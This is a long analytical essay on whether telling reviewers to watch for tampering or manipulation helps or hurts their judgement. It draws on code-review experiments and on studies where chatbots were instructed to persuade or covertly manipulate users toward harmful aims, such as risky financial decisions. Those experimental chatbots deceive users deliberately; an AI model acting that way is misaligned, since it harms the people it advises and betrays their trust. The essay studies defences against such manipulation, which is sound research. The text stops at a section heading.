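average Brier score = a × (1 − a) + (q − a)²

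Here a is the share of verdicts that are right and q is the stated confidence. The first part depends only on accuracy, and the second is the penalty for overconfidence or underconfidence, which is 0.0225 whenever confidence is 15 points too high or too low.

Lowering confidence from 90% to 75% improves the score only if accuracy has fallen below 82.5%, the midpoint between the two. If a reviewer misjudges every tampered answer but still judges 90% of the clean ones correctly, accuracy falls below 82.5% only when more than one answer in twelve is tampered with. If the rate is one in a thousand, accuracy is 89.9%, and a reviewer who has become noticeably less sure of every verdict is doubting too much.

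Doubt about particular answers is more useful. Suppose one answer in ten looks odd to a reviewer, who judges only half of those correctly and about 94% of the rest. Overall accuracy is still 90%. If the reviewer reports 50% confidence on the odd answers and 94% on the others, their Brier score is 0.072, which is better than the 0.09 they would get by reporting 90% every time. A warning that teaches reviewers which answers deserve doubt could therefore improve their calibration without making their verdicts more accurate.

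Suspicious people may also respond to doubt by not deciding. *Influences of distrust (and trust) on decision making* (Schul and Peri, 2015) compared people who expected a source of information to help them with people who expected it to harm them. Those who expected harm were more likely to make no decision, and the decisions they did make were more accurate. Some of that gain could come from leaving out hard cases. If the exam reviewer sends the tenth of the answers that are odd to a colleague, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 90% on all the answers to 94% on the rest, even though they judge no answer better than before. A study that lets warned reviewers say "unsure" therefore has to report how often they do so and who judges those answers instead.

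## Code reviewers told to look for security flaws

At many software companies, a programmer who changes a program must have a colleague read the code before it goes into use. The colleague comments on anything that looks wrong and approves the change once the programmer has dealt with the comments. In this process, called code review, the reviewer's primary task is to judge whether the code works and whether other programmers will be able to maintain it. An employer may also ask the reviewer to look for *vulnerabilities*, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit.

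Most reviewers don't seem to have security in mind until somebody raises it. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners what problems they look for, and only 9 mentioned security. When later asked about security, 111 said they always consider it. A request to look for vulnerabilities therefore resembles an instruction to watch for tampering, because reviewers already know how to do the job and are being asked to add a check they usually neglect.

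Unlike tampering, a vulnerability is usually an honest mistake. Experiments on code review can show how looking for a second kind of problem affects skilled work, but they don't measure the effects of suspecting another person.

### How much more reviewers find

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested such a request on 150 developers. Each reviewed the same 160 lines of code, which let people register for a website. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities. After a database error, the code wrote the user's email address and unprotected password to a log file. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

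The first group received no special instruction. The second read a definition of a vulnerability and learned that the researchers were interested in security issues. The third and fourth read the same text and also had a checklist, either a general 22-item one or a short one the researchers had tailored to this code.

| | People | Found the logged password | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
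| No security instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The published table gives 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.) The instruction greatly improved detection of both flaws, and neither checklist produced a significant further improvement.

Braz and colleagues say that instructed developers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is an *odds ratio*, which is easy to misread. The odds of finding a flaw are the number of people who found one divided by the number who did not. Without the instruction, 8 people found at least one of the two flaws and 25 found neither, so the odds were 0.32. In the three instructed groups together, 84 found at least one and 33 found neither, so the odds were 2.55, about eight times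 as high.

As a share of reviewers, the increase was threefold, from 24% to 72%. It could not have been eightfold, since eight times 24% is 192%. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of shares when an outcome is rare, but the two differ more as the outcome becomes common.

Tripling the number of people who find a flaw is a large improvement for a few sentences of instruction. A general readiness to object probably doesn't explain it, because reviewers got credit only if their comments identified the flaw. The instruction also had a clear effect after the researchers allowed for how long each person spent on the review. However, everyone saw the same flawed code and the study reports no false-alarm rate, so its data can't be used to calculate d′ or c.

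The experiment also cannot show whether the instruction harmed the rest of the review. The researchers had removed other problems from the code to keep them from affecting the results, so a security-minded reviewer had no ordinary bugs to overlook. The reviewers' own explanations suggest that the instruction might have done some harm. Those who missed the logged password without the instruction most often said they had concentrated on other things, and one mentioned the code's structure, readability and architecture. A reviewer who switches to security may well spend less time on those.

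The instruction also told reviewers that the researchers wanted them to look for security problems, which came close to replacing the primary task. If reviewers do divide their effort, a supervisor who asks for both the usual review and a search for tampering should expect a smaller gain in detection.

### A second look at code with an ordinary bug

An earlier experiment did leave an ordinary bug in the code. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 developers to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change contained one vulnerability and one *corner-case* bug, which makes a program go wrong only in an unusual situation.

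For 80 of the developers, the vulnerability was an SQL injection, a well-known flaw. The program put user input directly into a database command, so an attacker could type in extra commands. Of these 80 developers, 52 found it. The other 66 reviewed a version that failed to reject a negative number where only a positive one made sense, and 14 of them found the problem. Across both versions, 76 of the 146 developers found the ordinary bug.

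The researchers, who had not mentioned security until this point, told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked them to look again unless they thought they had already found it. Of the 80 who had missed it, 20 now found it. The warning helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number. A general warning apparently works best when people already know what the problem looks like.

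Nobody reported the ordinary bug on the second look. The researchers found no sign that people who caught one problem were more or less likely to catch the other, so about 38 of the 80 had probably not yet found the ordinary bug. If each of them had had even an 8% chance of reporting it, at least one almost certainly would have.

This fits the idea that a warning narrows the search, but there are other explanations. No group took a second look without a warning, and a bug that someone has missed once may be hard for that person to see. Some people may also have noticed the bug but not reported it because the researchers had asked about a vulnerability. A fair test would need a group asked to look again for any remaining problems, with no mention of security.

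Eight people said they had missed the vulnerability because they found the ordinary bug and thought it was what the warning meant. The exam reviewer, if told that an answer contains tampering, could likewise mistake an honest arithmetic slip for the tampering and stop looking.

The developers' comments also suggest two ways the warning worked. Those who found the SQL injection on the second look usually explained that they had needed a reminder to think about security (13 mentions). A lack of confidence was mentioned three times, by developers who had noticed the problem on the first look but had not been sure it counted. The warning made them more willing to report what they had already seen.

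### What a comment about one bug does to another

The best available test of harm to the primary task used a colleague's comment instead of a warning. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether seeing someone else's comment about one type of bug makes reviewers overlook other types. They recruited 85 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, and asked them to find as many bugs as possible in as little time as possible.

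Each developer reviewed one of two code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the reviewers saw a comment, supposedly from a previous reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers checked whether each reviewer found the other bug of that type and whether they found the bug of the different type.

The comment in the first change was about a type of bug that reviewers often neglect. A value in a program can be "null", meaning nothing is there, and a program that tries to use it may crash. When one part of a program passes a value to another, reviewers tend to assume that somebody has already checked it. The comment in the second change was about a corner-case bug, which reviewers normally look for.

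| | With the comment | Without the comment |
|---|---|---|
| **First change: comment about a null value** | | |
| Second null-value bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Bug of a different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| **Second change: comment about a corner case** | | |
| Second corner-case bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Bug of a different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

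The comment about a null value raised detection of the neglected bug about fivefold, a difference far too large to put down to chance. None of the other three differences was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise forget and do not stop them from finding others. *First Come First Served* (2022), a later paper on code review, summarizes this finding as showing that a comment does not lead reviewers to overlook other types of defect.

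The data are too weak to support that conclusion. In the first change, reviewers who saw the comment found the other bug 15 or 16 percentage points less often. The odds ratio was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 2.00. If 82% of reviewers find the bug without the comment, that interval corresponds to between 30% and 90% finding it with the comment. The result is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect, or a large loss of accuracy on the primary task.

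A standard formula gives the number of reviewers that such a comparison needs:

n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of reviewers in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 7.85 reflects the usual research standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that does not exist. For a fall from 82% to 67%, the formula gives about 130 reviewers per group, whereas the experiment had 21 in one group and 17 in the other.

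With groups that small, the study had a little under a one in five chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For an 80% chance, the comment would have had to cut the share of reviewers who found the bug by about 40 points, to around four in ten. The 50-point rise for the neglected bug was large enough for a study this size to detect. Small experiments on adding a second search will tend to detect the benefit and miss the harm whenever the benefit is larger.

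Spadini and colleagues considered whether they had too few participants. They argued that with about ten times as many people and the same proportions, any effect would be statistically significant but negligible. They based this on the phi coefficient, which measures how closely two yes-or-no variables are related and is 0 when they are unrelated. The argument holds for the other bug in the second change, where phi is 0.05 in size. In the first change it is 0.18, which researchers usually class as small, but a difference of that size would raise the share of reviewers who miss the bug from 18% to 33%.

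The second change gives less reason for concern, since detection of the other bug fell by only five points. But the comment in that change probably did little to redirect reviewers' search, because they already look for corner cases and it did not significantly improve their detection of the second one. If a second search harms the first by drawing attention away from it, a comment that draws little attention should do little harm. Combining the two changes gives an odds ratio of about 0.64 for detecting the other bug, with an interval from 0.25 to 1.6, which is too wide to show whether the comments reduced detection.

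Showing that a comment or a warning is harmless would take far more people. If 82% of reviewers find a bug with or without it, an experiment would need about 230 reviewers per group to have a good chance of ruling out a drop of ten percentage points, and about 930 per group to rule out a drop of five. Fewer people would be enough if each one judged many pieces of code, just as participants in laboratory studies of how monitoring affects performance judge many items, but a careful code review takes too long for anyone to do hundreds.

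### When the gain is worth the loss

For the first change, about 50 more reviewers in every 100 detected the neglected bug with the comment, and about 16 fewer detected the other one. Taken at face value, these figures favour the comment unless the second bug is much more serious.

The trade-off looks good partly because every reviewer's code contained the neglected bug. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 changes, each with an ordinary bug, and only 10 of them also contain the neglected kind. If a reminder had the same effects here, the team would catch 5 more of the neglected bugs and miss 157 more of the ordinary ones. Even if the reminder lowered detection of ordinary bugs by only one percentage point, the team would miss 10 more ordinary bugs to catch the extra 5. That could still be worthwhile if, for example, the rare bug gave an attacker a way in. To decide, the team would need to know the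 size of the loss, and an experiment with fewer than 40 reviewers cannot detect a loss of one point.

The same arithmetic applies to the exam reviewer, since tampering is likely to be much rarer than honest mistakes. A reviewer told to watch for tampering can catch much more of it and still let more wrong answers through overall.

### A measured trade-off

Another experiment found a clear loss as well as a gain, though it changed only the order in which reviewers saw the code. Programmers often write *tests*, short pieces of code that check whether the main program behaves as it should. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) asked 92 developers to review code changes seeded with problems. Some reviews showed the tests first and others showed the main code first, but reviewers could switch between them at any time. In a third version, reviewers saw only the main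 code.

| Share of problems found | Tests first | Main code first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% |
| Bugs in the main code | 28% | 33% |
| Maintenance problems in the main code | 8% | 21% |

Maintenance problems, such as misleading names and wrong documentation, make code harder to work on but don't stop it from running. Seeing the tests first more than doubled the detection of bugs in the tests and cut the detection of maintenance problems by more than half. Both differences were statistically significant. The small difference in bugs found in the main code and the difference in time were not significant. Time averaged 7 minutes 11 seconds with the tests first and 6 minutes 27 seconds with the main code first.

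Reviewers seem to have had a roughly fixed amount of effort and to have spent more of it on what they saw first. They did worse on maintenance, which they may have considered the least urgent part of the job. If watching for tampering has a similar effect, an experiment that counts only serious errors could miss the harm. The exam reviewer might still catch a wrong final answer but stop noticing a missing unit or a badly explained step.

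The two code changes contained only five maintenance problems between them, so the size of this loss depends heavily on those particular problems. Also, nobody asked these reviewers to look for anything unusual. Still, the experiment shows that experienced reviewers can get better at one part of a review and worse at another without taking noticeably longer. The reviewers would find this shift hard to detect.

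### Longer looks at code with an AI label

Labeling code as AI-written can prompt reviewers to check it more, even if nobody asks them to. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. Some sections were labeled as AI-written, although people had written all of the code. Each section carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference came from the label.

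People looked at a section for longer when it had the label. The difference was negligible for very short or simple sections. They looked about 5 seconds (a third) longer at a six-line section with more complicated logic, and about 15 seconds (60%) longer at a 25-line section. Having seen labelled code earlier did not detectably change how long they looked at later sections. This is more encouraging than the result of the word-judgement experiments, in which having to watch for something on some trials also slowed people on the others.

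The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Shorter jumps usually mean closer reading. The label had no detectable effect on jump length (estimate 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had only read it for longer.

That may be too harsh, because someone who rereads a difficult line three times also makes short jumps, and gains understanding from the repetition. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Settling the matter would require counting the faults that people caught. The researchers planted faults in all four files but told participants that they would not assess performance. They did not score detection, so the study measures attention but not accuracy.

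Some of the additional time may have gone to checking whether the code matched the request that someone had supposedly given the AI. Each label included this request, and 14 participants used it in their reviews. Several went back and forth between it and the code. This is a sensible way to review AI output, but these participants were responding to the request rather than to the warning that an AI wrote the code.

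The 32 people interviewed interpreted the same label differently. Twenty said it did not change what they looked for, and 12 said it did, though not all in the same way. People who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor style or inconsistency with the rest of the program, while people who trusted it less checked the logic more closely. A vague warning about tampering could likewise lead one exam reviewer to recheck the calculations and another to recheck the wording. If the warning made the first reviewer more accurate and the second less accurate, their average accuracy might not change.

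### Confidence after a reminder about security

None of these experiments asked reviewers to put a probability on their verdicts, so they don't directly measure calibration. The nearest evidence comes from people writing code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to set up a secure connection to a server and to let a program read someone's Gmail account with that person's permission. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and the other without it. The researchers told everyone beforehand that their code would be evaluated for security as well as correctness.

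None of the evaluated programs was fully secure. The developers knew that security mattered, but when they rated whether they had solved each task securely, only 4 of the 44 said they had not on the first task, and only 7 on the second. Copilot made no significant difference to these ratings.

Everyone in the study heard about security, so it can't show whether the reminder made people more confident, less confident or neither. The ratings used a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, which is too coarse for a Brier score. "Fully secure" is also a demanding standard, since one missing safeguard was enough to fail. In the first task, no program checked that the server's name matched the name on its security certificate. Developers who have never heard of that check have no reason to feel unsure about leaving it out.

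Lack of knowledge limited the code reviewers too. In Braz and colleagues' 2022 experiment, some reviewers missed the weak password scrambling despite being told to look for security flaws, and most of their explanations were that they lacked the necessary knowledge or experience. Telling people to look for a flaw helps those who would recognise it, but others may finish the review believing they have checked for security, and their approval may reassure colleagues more than it should.

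A specific request at the right moment can do more than a general notice at the start. Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security when they gave Copilot instructions. The researchers later returned to 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it in line with good security practice. Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 cases in which a program used an outdated security standard or specified none. It added the missing check on the server's name in 42% of cases. For the Gmail task, it gave no advice on several of the missing safeguards, despite the request.

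## People warned that an AI may be manipulating them

In several recent experiments, an AI system tried to mislead its users, and the researchers warned some of them. This is closer to the situation of an exam reviewer who may face tampering than code review is, because vulnerabilities in code are usually accidents. But the experiments with the largest effects measured how far the AI changed people's minds, not how well people judged whether it was right.

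### A short warning before a political conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with an AI model instructed to change their political views. In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Participants rated their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of at least three exchanges. The model argued against each participant's first answer, or for a randomly chosen side if that answer was near the middle.

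Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that chatbots make honest mistakes, but that someone can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, in which case they may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second study, another group read the same warning and also learned which way the model would argue.

Across both studies, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). Telling people which way the model was pushing them had no detectable further effect. In the second study, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, but each estimate could be off by more than three points either way.

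It is clearer that the warning worked than how much it reduced persuasion. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the effect in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40), about a quarter of the average 8.42-point shift among people without a warning. The two averages can differ because they weight the topics differently. The percentage reduction could also look smaller than it really was, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between, and here that drift counted as persuasion. If 2 of the 8.4 points were drift, a warning that removed 4 points would have cut the measured shift by 48% but the real persuasion by 63%.

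People's general trust in AI hardly changed. On a 100-point scale, it fell 0.83 points more in the warned groups than in the others, with an interval from 2.35 points more to 0.69 points less. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion without turning them against AI in general.

### Labels on each manipulative reply

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a much more detailed warning. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim. When the topic was money, for example, it nudged people towards high-risk decisions.

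After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of these people saw a notice that it could be manipulative. A small label then marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic and gave the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative wording, named the tactic and described the hidden motive it might serve. The other 250 people talked with the same chatbot without the notice or labels.

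People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. People who saw the labels were also less likely to agree that the chatbot had good intentions, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the other group. They rated its advice as more biased and said they were less likely to act on it.

Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs during the conversation, although the group with labels barely changed its beliefs. The study did not compare this confidence with a correct answer, so it can't show whether the labels improved calibration.

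Even with labels pointing out the manipulation, people mostly kept discussing the topic. Of their messages, 41% contained no resistance, another 28% disputed the content of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. The labels may have left people's attention on the main task because the software found the manipulation for them, whereas a reviewer told to watch for tampering also has to look for it.

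Software outside the laboratory could not detect tactics nearly as well, because it would have to identify them from the text alone. Smith and colleagues took the labels from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. When they had an AI model identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with two of the researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49.

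A tool that had to guess which replies were manipulative would also label some honest ones. Suppose 10 replies in 1,000 are manipulative, and the tool labels 8 of them and 10% of the other 990. It would produce 107 labels, 99 of them wrong. Nobody in the experiment saw a false label on good advice, so the results do not show how those 99 labels would affect people.

### Why a manipulative adviser is only half the test

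In both experiments, every participant interacted with a model that was trying to mislead or at least persuade them, so the results can't show whether warned people would have dismissed sound advice just as readily.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let s be the share of questions that a person gets right alone, r the share that the adviser gets right, and f the share of the time that the person follows the adviser. If people follow good and bad advice equally often,

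accuracy = f × r + (1 − f) × s

Suppose that s is 60% and that a warning halves f from 80% to 40%.

| Adviser | Accuracy without a warning | Accuracy with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 12% | 36% |
| Right 60% of the time | 60% | 60% |
| Right 90% of the time | 84% | 72% |

The warning triples people's accuracy when the adviser is manipulative but lowers it by 12 percentage points when the adviser is good. Because it makes people distrust good and bad advice alike, it raises overall accuracy only if more than one in three advisers is manipulative. If one in a hundred is, overall accuracy falls from 83% to 72%. A warning that made people follow only the bad advice less often would help in every case. An experiment with only manipulative advisers would give the same result for both kinds of warning.

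Orchinik and Rand call for work on reducing the influence of manipulative AI while keeping the benefit of accurate AI. They also call for tests of beneficial persuasion, such as conversations with AI that can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They add that most of their political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, so warnings may work differently on factual questions. Smith and colleagues note that badly calibrated warnings could make people too sceptical. They chose only harmful aims because they wanted to protect people from harmful manipulation, and they say this may have inflated the effect.

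General trust in AI stayed steady in Orchinik and Rand's studies, which is some reassurance, but a person can trust AI in general and still dismiss a particular conversation. People can also trust AI less and still be influenced by what it tells them. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on whether people notice when a chatbot is wrong, including an experiment by Spearing and colleagues. In that experiment, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods. Asking people about their trust in AI is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they take good advice from it.

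### A short lesson about ChatGPT

An experiment in Estonia did include good advice as well as bad. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with an answer and explanation from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Students first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and if they declined, they chose from four others.

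Before the puzzles, 17 students read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other 19 read a longer version, which took about four minutes and also covered how ChatGPT works, its typical errors and how to use it sensibly. In the table, declining ChatGPT's answer counts as an objection, and d′ and c are calculated from the group averages.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
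| Brief introduction | 56% | 19% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Lesson on errors and use | 49% | 37% | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The lesson nearly doubled how often students rejected right advice, a statistically significant increase. Students also accepted wrong advice less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, these results mean the lesson made students more willing to object but worse at telling good advice from bad. With so few students, though, the second effect could easily be due to chance.

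A simple shift in people's threshold for accepting advice remains a good explanation of the result. Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains it, because aversion should also have reduced acceptance of wrong advice. But their published averages are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points in that acceptance to a rise of 13. A fall of 18 points, which would match the rise in rejections of right advice, is well within that range.

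Rejecting wrong advice also did the students little good. Both groups together turned down 69 wrong answers, but then found the right one only 22 times, or 32% of the time. Guessing among four options would have given 25%. If that 32% applied to both groups, students who had the lesson solved about 40% of the puzzles, compared with 47% of the others. With advice that was right nine times in ten, the same behaviour would give 58% and 74%. (The design exaggerates the loss somewhat, because students who rejected a right answer could not go back to it.)

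The lesson did not significantly change how long students took over the first decision or how confident they were afterwards. As Puppart and Aru had expected, students who took longer over wrong advice were less likely to accept it. But students who took longer over right advice were also more likely to reject it, so taking longer was not a sign of better judgement.

Other lessons have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text about AI performing worse on unfamiliar data made people less likely to follow bad advice. They also cite one by Morrill and Noetel in which five minutes of reading reduced both kinds of mistake.

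### An instruction to stay sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI*, by Peters and Scharlau (2025), has the closest match to an instruction to watch for tampering. Its four small experiments involved 131 people in total. Participants sorted either abstract shapes that followed hidden rules or images that might be photographs or AI-generated. They worked alone first and then, at least a day later, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice became much less accurate for part of the second session.

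Before that session, some people read neutral information about the advice, while others read an instruction to remain sceptical and review each piece of it. The group told to be sceptical did worse, although Peters and Scharlau had expected it to do better, particularly when the advice got worse. The instruction didn't affect how much people said they trusted or distrusted the AI. In both groups, trust rose and distrust fell after the period of bad advice.

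This experiment had random assignment, a main task with right answers, and a mixture of good and bad advice, which is most of what is needed to test an instruction to watch for tampering. But the instruction was about mistakes, and nobody suggested that the AI might be deceiving people on purpose. Sorting images also leaves little to check, because a reviewer can only look at the photograph again, whereas the exam reviewer can rework the calculation.

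### Disclaimers and more specific warnings

Many chatbots carry a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings like this have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses.

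Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people, who answered questions from a law-school admission test or estimated quantities from pictures. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each measure made people rely less on wrong advice in at least some versions of the task, but the measures generally did not help people rely on the AI at the right times. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on it badly. Puppart and Aru read the same experiment more favourably, as evidence that disclaimers make people less likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice.

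More specific information seems to help more. When Cabrera and colleagues told people where a particular AI system tended to fail, they became better at detecting errors and using its advice in three kinds of task. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, while explanations alone made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it any easier to check.

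They also distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Most of the studies they reviewed measured only reliance. A reviewer who rejects an answer may have found an error or may simply have become suspicious, and measured reliance is the same in both cases.

Other general warnings do little, but Orchinik and Rand's halved the effect of political persuasion. One possible reason is that their warning mentioned motives, while the usual disclaimer mentions only mistakes. Another is that resistance was easy in the persuasion experiments. The model argued against people's existing views, so they could resist by keeping those views. Medical students deciding on a diagnosis, or students facing a puzzle they cannot solve, have no such default. Neither does an exam reviewer with a hard chemistry problem.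 Suspicion can stop the reviewer from accepting the answer, but the reviewer still needs to know the chemistry to judge it.

### Guidelines for checking an answer

Detailed guidance on what to check might help where suspicion alone does not. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested such guidance on 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 difficult questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right, but not always; its actual accuracy was 75%. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final probability.

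About half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation, one item might be to find the exact meaning of a particular Lojban word. This guidance is much more specific than a warning, and it concerns the main task directly.

The guidelines did not help. Participants who had them got 73% of the questions right and those without got 74%, a difference that was not significant. Always accepting GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%. In a further analysis that allowed for differences between people and between questions, the group with guidelines gained slightly less confidence in the right answers from start to finish.

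The loss seems to have come from cases where GPT-4 was right. In those cases, the group with guidelines moved less far towards its answer than the other group did, but both groups moved equally far when it was wrong. Puppart and Aru's students showed a similar pattern, in that they were more cautious mainly about good advice. Neither result is strong by itself, since the first comes from an unplanned analysis and the second from 36 students.

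The harm came partly from the quality of the guidelines. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful. Recchia and colleagues also suggest that the lists added to people's mental load and split their attention between their own ideas and the suggested ones. That would mean monitoring itself interfered with the task, although the experiment did not measure attention. The harm appeared only among the first 67 participants, who scored 72% with guidelines and 74% without. The guidelines made no detectable difference for the remaining 39, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer and were explicitly allowed to take longer. Because these changes were made together and the second group was small, the experiment can't show whether the money or the time removed the harm.

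In both groups, people also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after looking online, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who finds that one claim in an explanation is true may take this as support for the conclusion. A comparison group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also got 73% right.

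Their other study provides rare evidence on calibration. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with an earlier model, GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but people's accuracy did not improve significantly more with the arguments.

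However, their Brier scores were worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. (These figures are probably on Brier's original scale, where answering 50% every time scores 0.5.) The people who had seen only one side deferred to the model with more confidence, which usually improved their scores because the model was usually right.

### Learning which adviser to believe

People might not need a warning if they could learn from experience which advice to ignore. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI model that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. The researchers told students in the instructions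 that the adviser might not always be correct and urged them to think critically.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, an adviser that had been right on the first four persuaded 95% of students to change their answer, and one that had been wrong on all four persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but never learned the correct answers. The adviser with the perfect record then persuaded 90%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%. The instruction to think critically did not help these students work out which adviser to believe. Everybody read the same instruction, so the experiments do not show whether it had a smaller effect.

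Students in these two experiments were unsure of their answers to the fifth question, which made them easy to persuade. The third experiment used a question that each student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. It also assigned feedback at random. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer on this last question. The table shows how often it persuaded students who had a full conversation with it.

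| | Adviser right on the first four questions | Adviser wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

The two figures in the bottom row do not differ significantly. Feedback made students much better at resisting the adviser with the bad record but more vulnerable to the one with the good record, which persuaded two-thirds of them to abandon an answer they had been almost certain about.

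This is a problem when tampering is rare. Feedback works well against a source that is often wrong, because reviewers soon see its errors. But if only one answer in 1,000 is altered, the same feedback leads reviewers to trust the source, and they may then accept the altered answer because the others were sound. Checking each answer on its merits would avoid this, but the students were free to do that and often did not.

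Feedback also didn't help students understand why the advice was bad. In the first experiment, students whose adviser was always wrong recognised that the advice was often incorrect. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest error as an explanation at 5.7 and the true explanation, that the adviser had been instructed to mislead them, at 5.9. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice. If reviewers have the same difficulty, a supervisor can expect feedback to help them judge whether answers are correct, but should be cautious about their verdicts on whether anyone tampered with the answers.

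## Ways to organise a review that must do both jobs

A supervisor who wants to catch both honest mistakes and tampering can give the two jobs to different people, or to one person at different times. The table shows four ways to arrange the work on the exam answers.

| Arrangement | What reviewers see | What they record | Cost it avoids | Cost it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer does both at once | The answer and the watch instruction | A verdict on the chemistry and one on tampering | A second reading | Divided attention, and suspicion that affects the chemistry verdict |
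| One reviewer makes two passes | The answer, then the same answer with the instruction | A final chemistry verdict, then one on tampering | Searching for tricks while judging the chemistry | Time for the second reading |
| Two reviewers take one job each | The answer and the instructions for one job | One verdict each, hidden from the other | Switching between jobs | A second person's pay, and conflicts to settle |
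| A program raises specific alerts | The answer, with alerts on a few | A chemistry verdict and a response to each alert | Constant searching | False alerts, and tampering that the program can't recognise |

### One reviewer, in one pass or two

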